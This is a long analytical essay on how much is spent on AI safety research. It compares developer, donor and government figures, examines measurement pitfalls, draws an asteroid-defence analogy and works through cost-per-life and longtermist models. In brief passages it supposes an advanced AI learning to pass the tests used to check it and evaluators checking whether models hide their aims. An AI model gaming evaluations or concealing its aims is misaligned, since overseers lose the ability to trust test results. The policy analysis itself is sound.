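Chevalier wrote in September 2025 that Congress and the president had maintained planetary defence spending in their 2026 budgets while reducing spending on AI risk. She put planetary defence at roughly $300 million for 2025, but gave no amount or source for the AI cut. She wrote before the fiscal year began on 1 October, and the NASA document in her references is a budget request, which Congress can change. Her statement is some evidence of what the government planned that summer, but a poor guide to what agencies spent on AI safety in 2026.

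Spending on AI safety research is also harder to check than spending on asteroid defence. NASA has a Planetary Defense Coordination Office, so a reader knows where to start looking. AI safety research could be funded by a standards agency, a science funder or the military, often within a larger AI programme. Anyone compiling a reliable federal total would have to identify the relevant projects and apply the same definition to the previous year.

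Even then, US spending would be only part of the world total, which would also have to include the budgets of government AI safety institutes elsewhere. Britain pioneered these institutes, and other countries have since adopted the model, as the Astralis Foundation notes.

### The disclosed figures side by side

| Payer | Figure | Date | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
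| Anthropic (developer) | 6% of research compute, or at most about $537 million per half-year | Share from July 2026, costs from January to June 2026 | Compute for alignment, interpretability, evaluations and similar work | Staff, and compute that served capability equally |
| Anthropic (developer) | $200 million commitment | October 2026 | Study of AI's economic and social effects, with governments | How much of it is safety research |
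| Thinking Machines (developer) | Up to $50,000 per grant | August 2026 | Credits for research on open-weight models | The company's own safety work |
| Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures (donors) | Around $10 million | October 2026 | Grants on the role of middle powers | Their other grants, and all other donors |
| US government | A cut of unstated size | September 2025 | Planned 2026 spending on AI risk | The amount and the agencies |

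These figures don't give a reliable total for developers, donors or governments. Adding them together would combine an upper limit, a pledge and a budget that cover different periods.

### Comparison with spending on chips and data centres

Even the ceiling for Anthropic, $537 million, is small next to what the company has agreed to pay for chips. The Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity in their deal is available, which it expects in December 2026. At that rate, $537 million would cover a little over five days, and the whole Astralis call less than two and a half hours.

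In September, The Indian Express reported that Anthropic had at least $518 billion in future computing and infrastructure obligations. In October, the newspaper cited a tally of up to $807 billion, which included conditional deals. Mint later reported $900.9 billion in long-term commitments, mostly for computing. Only about half of the $900.9 billion is due by the end of 2030, so comparing the full amount with one year of safety spending would greatly exaggerate the gap.

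Figures for capital spending, which is companies' investment in buildings and equipment, can also include the same chips twice. If a cloud company builds a data centre and rents it to a developer, the chips appear as the cloud company's investment and again in the developer's costs. Epoch AI avoids this by separating the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns. Data centres also last for years and serve paying customers, so a funder learns more from comparing safety research with other research in the same period. In Anthropic's July week, the rest of research and development used nearly 16 times as much compute as safety did.

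### Counting publications

Counting publications is a way to measure safety research without relying on companies to disclose their spending. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that 1 to 3% of AI publications are about safety.

A newer count, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, covers 59 blog posts from OpenAI (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, whose index starts in 2023. A language model used each title to estimate the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The analysts rounded the safety probability to a yes or a no, then estimated how each company's safety share changed over time.

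This method can't update the 1 to 3% range because it covers only three companies. It also depends on what they choose to publish. A developer that shares its safety findings but keeps its best training methods secret will look more devoted to safety than it is. Rounding adds error too, since a title with a 51% chance of being about safety counts in full, while one with a 49% chance isn't counted. The analysts discount the gap between Google DeepMind and the other two, whose outputs come from blogs rather than an index of papers. Any count of papers also gives a week's work the same weight as a project that cost millions.

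### How the measurement goes wrong

All of these figures depend on what counts as safety research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to separate safety from capabilities research so that laws or voluntary agreements could limit the compute companies use to improve capabilities. They wanted a definition that companies couldn't escape by reframing their activities, but conceded that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect one. In doubtful cases, they would rather count safety work as capabilities research than the reverse.

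They also treat work that needs little compute as negligible. That makes sense for a limit on compute, but a funder who copied the rule would leave out most theory and governance research, which companies are least likely to fund.

Companies can also relabel product work as safety research. Suppose a developer uses 6% of its research compute for work that only improves safety, and another 10% for making its product follow instructions, which helps both safety and sales. It could report its safety share as either 6% or 16%. If the reported share jumps from one year to the next, a funder should check whether the definition changed before concluding that safety research grew.

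The total used to calculate the share spent on safety can also be wrong. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that a narrow view of what counts would let developers exclude some of their activities. It recommends counting all the technical costs and compute that go into a system, partly to stop developers from using one model's output to train a second (distillation) and counting only the second. The paper is mainly about regulation, but such omissions would also inflate the share spent on safety. A developer that spends 6 of its 100 units of compute on safety, but leaves 40 units of other work out of the total, could report 10% instead of 6%.

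Joint funding leads to double counting. The Astralis call is a collaboration with Macroscopic Ventures, so if both listed the full $10 million, adding their figures would give $20 million. Credits that a developer gives a university are also counted twice if both report them. Recording funding only under its original source solves this, as long as joint funders disclose how they split the cost.

Secret internal budgets are harder to measure. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job that runs on their chips, with its length and purpose, so that auditors can check the shares the companies publish. The paper's sample log lists monitoring separately from research. Dean and Larsen think that, with extra checks, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough for their example, in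 which capability research falls from 66% of compute to 20%. But if the error is in percentage points, it is as large as the whole safety share that Anthropic reported.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring companies to reserve some compute for safety research and publish nearly all the code and results that come from it. Auditors would then not have to decide what counts as safety research, because a company would have little reason to use that compute for capability research if its rivals could read the results.

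### Why a small share does not prove under-supply

Even if everyone agreed that safety received 6% of research compute, that wouldn't show that 6% is too little. Brakes make up a small part of the price of a car, and doubling what a manufacturer spends on them wouldn't make the car twice as safe. According to Infobae, Anthropic pointed out that safety research tends to need less compute than training the largest models, so safety's share could be low even at a developer that funded every worthwhile project.

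Safety's share of spending can also fall while the amount spent on it rises. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs grew from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion a year later. If safety had taken 20% (an invented number) of the earlier sum and 6% of the later one, spending on safety would have risen from $466 million to $537 million.

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Growiec and Prettner, bases its finding of underinvestment on how much a planner acting for all of humanity would pay to reduce the risk of extinction. That amount shows how valuable reducing that risk would be, but establishing underinvestment also requires knowing how much risk the next $100 million of research would remove.

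The best evidence would come from collecting proposals that developers and donors narrowly turned down and asking independent researchers whether the expected benefits exceeded the costs. Safety researchers inside a developer could record how often they ask for compute and don't get it, and what they would have used it for. Anthropic's statement that safety competes with model development for resources suggests that this happens, but doesn't show how often or how much it matters. Funders could also compare the work groups did before and after their budgets grew quickly. If the extra work was much worse, the field may lack good ideas or trained people more than it lacks money.

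Cash doesn't appear to limit safety research at Anthropic. Thezvi reports that the company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. A $50 million donation to Anthropic for safety research would increase that by less than 0.04%, whereas the same money could employ 250 researchers at outside institutes for a year if each cost $200,000.

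## Testing the comparison with asteroid defence

Asteroid defence is the nearest thing to a precedent for paying to prevent human extinction. Governments have funded it for three decades and published most of the costs and odds, so a funder can check how the argument for outside money worked in practice.

In a 2019 post for the Hoover Institution, the economist David Henderson noted that Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok use asteroid deflection in their economics textbook as the classic example of a public good, because deflecting a large asteroid protects every country. Deflecting a smaller asteroid fits the definition less well, since one that could destroy only a single city threatens only the people near it. But as Chevalier points out, astronomers may not know which city is at risk until very late, so a country that prepares early can't know that it is protecting itself.

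Henderson thought that the American government was almost certainly underinvesting too, because officials have little more reason than companies to supply a public good.

### What governments have paid for

NASA began the Spaceguard Survey, a search for asteroids that pass near the Earth, in the 1990s without a disaster to prompt it. The survey takes its name from a novel in which, as Big Think recounts, the world's government acts only after an asteroid hits Italy.

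In 1998, Congress set a goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide by 2008. An asteroid that size could ruin harvests around the world. NASA missed the deadline but had found about 93% of these asteroids by September 2011, according to Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid detection* (2013). *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) puts the cost of the search at $71 million by 2012.

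The next stage went more slowly. In 2005, Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. There are about 25,000 of these objects, each big enough to destroy a city. Congress provided little money at first. In 2013, Open Philanthropy reported that the search was getting about $20 million a year but would need $50 million a year to finish even ten years late.

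Spending rose from 2015, when NASA set up its Planetary Defense Coordination Office and work began on DART, a spacecraft built to hit an asteroid. In 2022 DART hit a harmless asteroid and changed its path. The European Space Agency launched a follow-up mission, Hera, in 2024 at a cost of about $398 million. Chevalier found no meaningful spending by other countries.

Most of NASA's money for planetary defence now goes to one space telescope, NEO Surveyor. It accounted for $266.3 million of the $304.2 million requested for 2026 (NASA, *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement*, 2025). The same White House budget would have cut NASA's science spending by 47%, but Congress rejected nearly all of the cuts and gave the telescope $300 million, more than requested (Kiraly, *You just saved NASA's budget*, 2026). The White House then proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 46% for 2027 (Dreier, *The FY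 2027 NASA budget request*, 2026). The House committee's bill for that year again protects the telescope, with at least $283.7 million (SpacePolicyOnline, *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*).

These sums are temporarily high because NASA is building the telescope. It projected that planetary defence would cost $346.3 million in 2027 but only $81 million in 2028, once it had paid for most of the telescope. The normal cost of asteroid defence is therefore well below $300 million a year.

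NASA was still building the telescope in October 2026 (NASA, 2026). Artvoice's *Asteroids Aren’t New — But NASA’s Budget Crisis Is* (2026) cites a NASA Inspector General report that put the launch in 2027 or 2028 and the cost at $1.6 billion, up from $1 billion. Dreier (2023) expected the telescope to catalogue nearly all the 140-metre objects within ten years of launch, compared with at least 30 years for telescopes on the ground. On that schedule, NASA will not meet Congress's 2020 target until the late 2030s.

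So the American government paid for protection that no company was going to sell, which supports premise 5. But it was slow, even though asteroid defence was an easy case politically. In a 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults said that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it.

### The telescope that donors did not buy

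Donors had a chance to move faster. In 2012 the B612 Foundation, a Californian non-profit, announced a $450 million space telescope called Sentinel, meant to find 90% of the 140-metre asteroids. The foundation planned to raise the money from donors, as a museum does for a new building.

The foundation needed $30 million to $40 million a year. It raised about $1.2 million in 2012 and $1.6 million in 2013, according to Scientific American's *Private-Sector Plan to Spot Earth-Threatening Asteroids Struggles to Launch*. The total for the two years was about 0.6% of the telescope's cost. SpaceNews reported that the foundation spent more than $1.5 million in 2013 on salaries, consultants and other expenses, and ended the year with less than $1 million in assets.

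NASA had agreed to help Sentinel send its data back to Earth, with no payment on either side. Sentinel was due to pass its first design review in October 2013 and launch in December 2016. In August 2015 NASA ended the agreement because the foundation had missed its milestones. The foundation promised to carry on, but by 2017 it was planning a group of small satellites instead (Reitsema 2017, *A Look at the 2017 Updated Report on the Threat*).

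Sentinel's failed donation drive may have delayed the alternative, NEOCam, an asteroid telescope that a team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory first proposed in 2006 and that later became NEO Surveyor. Some scientists feared that Sentinel would hurt NEOCam's chances, since NASA had less reason to pay for a telescope that someone else had promised to build. In early 2015, Scientific American reported, NASA told an advisory panel that it was re-examining its "reliance on the private sector" for a survey from space. Nobody has shown that NEOCam would have flown sooner without Sentinel, and B612's spokeswoman said the foundation had stepped in only because no one else was solving the problem. If Sentinel did delay NEOCam, this was an unusual form of crowding out, in which a promise of private money displaced public money even though the private money never came.

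Safety research is easier for donors to fund than an asteroid telescope because it comes in smaller pieces. A telescope is useless until it is finished, but $2 million can pay for a small safety team that produces something useful within a year. Some safety projects, such as a large computing cluster for outside researchers, also work only at full size. A donor who announces such a project without the money to finish it could give a government a reason to wait.

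### What America paid per life

Chevalier used asteroid defence to check whether governments really spend as much on survival as Jones's model of AI risk recommends. That model values an American life at about $7.5 million. She worked out what value of life would justify the sum America actually spent on asteroids:

1. An asteroid that might end civilisation strikes about once in 700,000 years, and one that could destroy a city about once in 20,000 years.
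2. The United States covers about 2% of the Earth's surface, so a city-killer should hit it about once in a million years. Adding the two risks gives about 2.4 in a million per year.
3. Chevalier guesses that the work since 2015 has permanently halved this risk. Over ten years, that is a cut of 1.2 in 100,000.
4. Multiplying by 340 million Americans gives about 4,080 lives. At a generous estimate of $3 billion in total, each cost about $0.74 million, which Chevalier rounds to $0.75 million.

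That is a tenth of Jones's figure. If an extra dollar buys as much safety as the earlier ones did, the government should have spent more.

Step 4 mistakenly assumes that a city-killer asteroid landing in the United States would kill all 340 million Americans. If it killed a million people, that part of the risk would account for about five of the 4,080 lives. Without the city-killers, the cost per life is about $1.2 million.

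The ten-year limit has the opposite effect. Chevalier describes the reduction in risk as permanent, apart from some upkeep, but counts only a decade of it. Counting 50 years, and ignoring discounting and upkeep, lowers the cost to about $0.25 million.

A third problem, more important than the other two, is that the 1-in-700,000 figure is the natural rate of large impacts, before anyone looked for the asteroids. By 2015, Scientific American reported, surveys had found about 90% of the asteroids wider than a kilometre, and none of those was going to hit the Earth any time soon. That progress was mostly the result of the cheap Spaceguard search. The $3 billion could reduce only the remaining risk, which was perhaps a tenth of the original.

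| Assumptions | American lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Chevalier's original | 4,080 | $0.74 million |
| No city-killers | 2,430 | $1.2 million |
| No city-killers, benefit lasts 50 years | 12,100 | $0.25 million |
| No city-killers, a tenth of the large-asteroid risk left in 2015, benefit lasts 10 years | 243 | $12 million |
| The same, but benefit lasts 50 years | 1,210 | $2.5 million |

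The last two rows fit the history best, and Jones's $7.5 million lies between them. Both rows also assume that a large asteroid would kill every American. NASA estimated in 1992 that one between 1 and 10 kilometres wide could kill a quarter of humanity. If it killed a quarter of Americans, the costs would be four times as high, about $49 million and $10 million. On those numbers, the American government has spent more on asteroids since 2015 than the benefit to its own citizens' lives would justify.

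About 1 person in 24 is American, so if we count everyone on Earth, the same spending cost between $0.4 million and $2 million per life, which is cheap by the standards of American regulators. Asteroid defence therefore looks well worth buying for the world as a whole, but doubtful for any one country that pays alone. America paid for it even though most of the benefit went to foreigners, which makes the record somewhat more encouraging for a funder of AI safety than Chevalier suggests.

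These figures are all averages, but deciding whether to fund the next project requires knowing the cost of the next life saved. According to Open Philanthropy, the astronomer Alan Harris estimated in 2012 that another 16 years of surveys would cost about $1 billion and cut expected deaths worldwide from 64 to 33 a year. That is about $2 million per death avoided, or nearly $50 million per American death avoided. Harris thought the surveys' real value was scientific.

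Reitsema, who ran the Sentinel mission, objected to judging surveys by cost per life. He argued that asteroid strikes are random, that people don't respond to disasters as long-run averages, and that an explosion over a large city could change society in ways a death count doesn't capture. He is right that the metric leaves things out, but his foundation also wanted to search for much smaller asteroids, and that search looks least worthwhile when judged by deaths.

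Chevalier offers two explanations for low spending. People may mind extinction less than the sum of everyone's deaths would imply, or they may mind it a great deal but be unable to judge tiny probabilities and so put little pressure on politicians. She expects the second problem to be worse for AI, since voters can't tell whether a government is spending enough when experts disagree about the risk.

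### Why finding an asteroid is not enough

The National Research Council estimated that the first surveys cut expected deaths from asteroids from more than 1,000 a year to 91. Astronomers mostly learned that the asteroids they had found were going to miss, so the drop doesn't mean that the surveys saved 900 people a year. A search saves lives only if it finds an asteroid that will hit and somebody can then do something about it.

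Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, builds this into a formula:

cost per life saved = C / (P × D × A)

C is the cost of the search, P is the chance of an impact in the next century, estimated before the search, D is the number of deaths an impact would cause, and A is the chance that a warning would prevent them. For asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometres wide, Newberry uses a cost of $600 million, a 1-in-5,000 chance of impact, 1.9 billion deaths and a 1-in-20 chance of preventing them. This gives about $31,600 per life saved, with no value placed on future generations.

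The $600 million covers spending up to about 2019, although NASA had found most of the large asteroids by 2012. With the earlier cost of about $70 million, Newberry's formula gives $3,700 per life. That is close to the roughly $4,000 it costs to save a life with malaria bed nets, one of the most effective forms of charity known. A funder who cares only about people alive now could therefore have supported Spaceguard.

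The remaining search is much worse value. Newberry puts its cost at about $1.2 billion and the remaining chance of a catastrophic impact this century at 1 in 120,000. He calculates a cost of $75,000 per life saved, but that leaves out his own estimate of a 1-in-20 chance that a warning would help. Including it raises the cost to about $1.5 million per life. An American regulator would still approve the project at that price, but a donor who could buy bed nets instead would not fund it.

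The value of A is a guess. Newberry calls it a placeholder because nobody has ever averted an impact. He also avoids discussing deflection in detail because some of the information could be dangerous.

Newberry's formula also applies to testing AI models. Suppose an evaluator spends $10 million checking whether models hide their aims. If the models are honest, people can worry less, but the evaluator has prevented no harm. The money saves lives when the evaluator finds a dangerous model and somebody then fixes it or stops its release. If the developer would release it anyway, A is close to zero and even a perfect test achieves little. So the case for funding tests depends partly on who can act on the results.

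### One payer or restraint by everyone

The economist Scott Barrett groups global public goods according to whose effort determines their supply. AI Impacts (2016) applied his categories to advanced AI.

| Barrett's type | What supply depends on | Barrett's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The one best effort, by a country or a group | Asteroid defence, knowledge |
| Weakest link | The least effort made by any country | Eradicating a disease, securing nuclear materials |
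| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all countries | Limiting climate change |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Not using nuclear weapons |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time |

Asteroid defence is the easy type because one capable country can supply it for everyone, and may find it worthwhile to do so alone. Other countries may argue about who should pay, but they can't undo the result. The American record fits this, but it also shows that a country willing to pay may be slow to act.

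AI Impacts put the technical problems of AI safety in the same group. If one laboratory works out how to make an advanced system pursue the right goals, the knowledge is available to everyone. On this view, a single rich government, or even a large foundation, could pay for the necessary research.

The other part of the problem needs mutual restraint. The first country to build a superintelligent system might use it to dominate the rest, and fear of that could start a race in which everyone neglects safety. Research by one country can't prevent another from racing. AI Impacts suggested treaties and a taboo like the one against using nuclear weapons, which has held since 1945.

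AI Impacts was considering a future in which governments led AI development. Companies lead it now, which changes who has to show restraint, but the distinction still holds. It also suggests that technical safety is less like asteroid defence than AI Impacts thought. Once a spacecraft has deflected an asteroid, nobody else has to do anything. An alignment method protects people only if every developer of a dangerous system uses it, and a developer may refuse if the method is slow or expensive. Discovering the method takes a single best effort, but getting everyone to use it is closer to a weakest-link problem. Security is similar, because thieves can steal a dangerous model from whichever developer guards it least well.

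Funders have a reason to prefer methods that are cheap to adopt. A technique that removes 90% of a danger but doubles the cost of training might do less good than one that removes 50% and costs nothing, if most developers would reject the first.

Chevalier adds that if America slows its own AI development, countries that badly need the economic gains might speed up theirs and raise the risk for everybody.

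### Where the two cases differ

| | Asteroids | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of risk | Orbits that ignore what people do | Decisions by developers, governments and users, and perhaps by the AI itself |
| Known odds | Calculated from craters, surveys and physics | Expert opinion, which varies enormously |
| Proven remedy | One successful deflection of a harmless asteroid | Methods that help with current models, none proven on far more capable ones |
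| Warning time | Often decades for large asteroids, much less for comets | Unknown, perhaps very short |
| Commercial pressure | Almost none in either direction | Strong pressure to build, some pressure to build safely |
| Dual use | Deflection could in theory aim an asteroid at the Earth | Safety research often makes models more capable or useful |

The analogy is weakest on the source of the risk. Research doesn't change how fast an asteroid moves, but AI developers may well move faster when safety research makes speed less dangerous, as they do in Gan's model. An advanced AI system might also learn to pass the tests that people use to check it. So a funder who multiplies the size of the risk by the quality of the research, as one reasonably can for asteroids, will probably overestimate the benefit of AI safety research.

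Better observation also helps more with asteroids than with AI. In February 2025 the estimated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth peaked at 3%, and astronomers soon ruled out the danger by tracking it for longer. No equivalent measurement can settle whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.4% or 10%. Models improve while people study them, so people may learn little about next year's model by testing today's.

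Asteroid deflection is less ready than DART's success suggests. Nancy Chabot, a leader of that mission, said in 2026 that "we don't have another DART just lying around", Artvoice reported. A 2006 NASA study cited by Open Philanthropy found that a deflection campaign might have to be 100 to 1,000 times more reliable than current space missions. But engineers know they need to change an asteroid's orbit by a measurable amount, while alignment researchers don't yet agree on how to recognise success in a system more capable than they are.

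Commercial incentives make AI different from asteroids in two ways. First, AI developers earn billions from the systems that create the risk, while no company makes money by bringing asteroids closer, so the AI problem is harder. Second, money for AI safety can displace a developer's own spending. Public money for asteroid defence displaced almost nothing, because nobody had a commercial reason to build an asteroid telescope. Using asteroids to show that markets supply *no* protection against AI therefore overstates premise 3.

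Dual use is a concern for both asteroid defence and AI safety research, but a much smaller one for asteroid defence. Turning an asteroid into a weapon would require finding a suitable one and spending years on work that other countries could see through their telescopes. A method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably is useful to anyone, including people who give it harmful instructions, and it may make the next model more profitable to build.

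The estimated risk from AI is far higher than the risk from asteroids, which favours spending on AI. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that the remaining chance of a 10-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth this century is 1 in 150 million. Even the superforecasters' estimate for AI, 0.38%, is more than 500,000 times higher. Research on AI could therefore be far less dependable than a telescope and still prevent more expected harm per dollar.

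### What $100 buys

Greaves and MacAskill try to quantify that trade-off in their defence of strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. They estimate how many lives $100 would save, in expectation, if society spent it in different ways.

They first estimate the expected number of people who will ever live. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, which allows for space settlement and conscious digital beings. Their low estimate is 10¹⁸. Their restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, assumes that humanity stays on Earth for about a million years with 10 billion lives per century.

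The Spaceguard estimate considers the threat from a 10-kilometre asteroid. Before the search, the chance of one hitting Earth this century was about 1 in 1.5 million. The estimate assumes a 1% chance that such an impact would end humanity, and that a warning would reduce that risk by 5%. Multiplying these figures and dividing by the $71 million cost gives a reduction in extinction risk of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ per $100. Multiplied by 10²⁴ future lives, that is about 500 million expected lives saved per $100.

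For AI, they start with a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction over the next century, which they consider highly conservative. They then estimate that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent the catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen, lowering its probability by at least 1 in 100,000.

| Use of $100 | Lives saved, main estimate | Low estimate | Restricted estimate |
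|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bed nets, near-term benefits only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Whether asteroid detection is a better use of money than bed nets depends on which estimate is used. Further detection saves 12 million times as many lives per dollar as bed nets on the main estimate, but only about 1/900 as many on the restricted one. Spaceguard beats bed nets on the restricted estimate only because Greaves and MacAskill use a cost of $71 million. With Newberry's figure of $600 million, $100 spent on Spaceguard saves about 0.006 lives, fewer than $100 spent on bed nets.

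AI safety ranks first in every column. On the restricted estimate, it would still match bed nets even if Greaves and MacAskill had overestimated its effect 4,000-fold. It is also cost-effective when future people are not counted. Reducing the chance that 8 billion people die by 1 in 100,000 saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. Counting only Americans, the cost is about $290,000 per life, well below Jones's $7.5 million.

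But the two kinds of estimate rest on very different evidence. Astronomers can check how often asteroids strike and how many they have found. Greaves and MacAskill admit that "there is no hard quantitative evidence" behind estimates for AI safety. Their most important figure, that $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes, is their own judgement. The success of asteroid surveys doesn't support it, because finding asteroids is no evidence that alignment research works.

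The field has also grown. In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill could name only one major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, and it was spending under $30 million a year. They called this neglect crucial to their argument. The best opportunities from that time may already have funding, so additional money may achieve less. In asteroid detection, the first $71 million bought much more safety than the next $1.2 billion would.

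### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, accepts for the sake of argument that Spaceguard may have been worth funding for its effect on the far future. He denies that this tells us much about other projects. Most attempts to improve the far future, he argues, face three difficulties that Spaceguard mostly avoided:

- **Rapid diminution.** Large, lasting effects are usually so improbable that they add little to a project's expected value. The populations of Hiroshima and Nagasaki returned to their pre-war levels by the mid-1950s.
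- **Washing out.** When evidence is thin, a project may be nearly as likely to do harm as good, and the two possibilities largely cancel.
- **Option unawareness.** A very good option may exist without anyone knowing what it is.

Preventing extinction clearly has a lasting effect, astronomers have a good record of long-range prediction, and Congress knew what it was paying for when it funded asteroid defence. With AI, the forecasts are much less reliable and people disagree about which research would help.

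Thorstad's best example of washing out is OpenAI. Donors worried about the long-term future put at least $30 million into it, hoping to make the industry more careful. They may instead have helped to build a company that develops dangerous systems, and they lost their board seats after a dispute in late 2023. An asteroid survey is very unlikely to backfire this way. But the example counts most strongly against grants to developers. Paying an independent group to test models does not itself make them more powerful, although the results may help developers improve their products.

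Thorstad may even concede too much about asteroids. He calculates that Spaceguard cost about $7 per future life on the lowest estimate of the number of future people, 10¹³. But his stated inputs are a $70 million cost, one large impact every 6,000 centuries and a one-in-a-million chance that such an impact causes extinction, which give about $42,000 per life. The $7 figure is correct only if a large impact this century is certain. With 10¹³ future people, Spaceguard was therefore a worse buy than bed nets, and even this easy case for longtermism depends on the number of future people being very large.

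A second paper questions whether the future is that large. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that people who make these calculations often forget that humanity must survive every later danger as well. If the risk of extinction is *r* in every century and *N* people live in each, the expected number of future lives is

N × (1 − r) / r

With 10 billion lives per century and a 20% risk of catastrophe each century, the expected number of future lives is 40 billion, compared with 10¹⁴ in the restricted estimate. With a 1% risk, it is about a trillion. Oddly, this means that the more dangerous someone thinks the future is, the less they should expect to gain from preventing any one catastrophe, because another will probably follow.

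Thorstad also thinks the future population may be small even without a catastrophe. If birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born.

If there are 40 billion future lives, Greaves and MacAskill's results imply that $100 spent on Spaceguard saves 0.00002 of them, over 1,000 times fewer than the same sum spent on bed nets. Spending $100 on AI safety saves 0.04, still slightly more than the 0.025 for bed nets. Spaceguard has the best evidence behind it, while the AI safety figure is based on a guess, so a sceptic will conclude that AI safety beats bed nets only because of that guess.

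Someone who believes in a 20% risk per century can reply that AI probably accounts for much of that risk, so 0.1% is far too low for AI. Raising the AI figure to 10%, the top of the range of expert estimates that Greaves and MacAskill report, increases the number of lives saved from 0.04 to 4. This still assumes that $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes.

The main reply to the problem of later dangers is that they may not last. Risk could be high now, while people learn to handle powerful technologies, and then fall permanently to a very low level, which philosophers call the *time of perils* hypothesis. If it is true, surviving the arrival of advanced AI would open up a long future, and the astronomical estimates would apply again. Thorstad accepts this but sees reasons to doubt the hypothesis, since risk would have to fall by many orders of magnitude and stay low for the rest of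 human history.

When evidence is thin, Greaves and MacAskill instead propose paying for better evidence. If nobody knows which AI safety projects work, research that compares them could improve later grants. This is a good reason to fund some evaluation, but the benefit depends on researchers finding out which projects work in time to guide those grants.

Longtermists can also point out that their general thesis needs only one project with large enough benefits for the far future. A donation to asteroid detection would be enough, even if all of Thorstad's doubts about AI were justified. This argument might save the thesis, but it gives no reason to fund AI safety. It also gets weaker as the risk from AI rises, because detecting asteroids does little good if civilisation ends before one threatens it.

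## Estimating how much spending the risk justifies

A funder can estimate what people alive today should pay to make AI safer without giving any weight to future generations. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, that $100,000 comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year.

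But $100,000 is what people would pay to remove the whole danger. How much they should spend also depends on how much of the danger the money removes, which nobody has measured.

### Jones's condition

Jones imagines one typical person who has an income *y*, spends *x* of it on reducing the risk, and consumes the rest, *c*. The chance of extinction, δ, falls as *x* rises. If extinction comes, it comes once, at the end of a period of perhaps ten years. Anyone who survives enjoys the rest of their life, which has a value *V*, multiplied by a discount factor β because it lies in the future. The person chooses *x* to make this as large as possible:

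u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u(c) is the satisfaction that the person gets from consumption now. The answer follows in three steps:

1. The person should keep spending until the last dollar costs as much satisfaction as it gains. The cost is u′(c), the satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption. The gain is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life it protects. So u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV.
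2. Multiply both sides by *x*, and divide both by u′(c) × c. The left side becomes x/c, spending relative to consumption.
3. Split the right side into three parts by multiplying and dividing by δ.

The result is

x / c = effectiveness × risk × value of life

*Effectiveness* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. *Risk* is the chance of extinction that remains at that level of spending. The *value of life* is the value of a person's remaining years divided by their annual consumption.

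For a rough estimate, Jones takes a low value for each part. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of consumption. He sets the risk at 1% over two decades, well below the 5% median in Grace's survey. He sets effectiveness at 0.01, which means that doubling the spending would lower a 1% risk only to about 0.993%. Multiplying the three gives

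0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Jones concludes that it could be worth spending at least 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk.

### The full model

In the rough estimate, effectiveness is a fixed number. In the full model, Jones lets it change with spending, using this formula for the risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × e^(−αx)

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of it, and α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half, so even unlimited spending would leave a risk of 0.5%. Jones chooses α so that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total from 1% to 0.75%. The baseline also assumes that the danger arrives after ten years.

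With these numbers, the model recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
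| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

More effective spending can justify a smaller budget. If spending a year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk instead of half, the best budget falls from 15.8% to 12.5%, because less money is needed to remove most of that risk.

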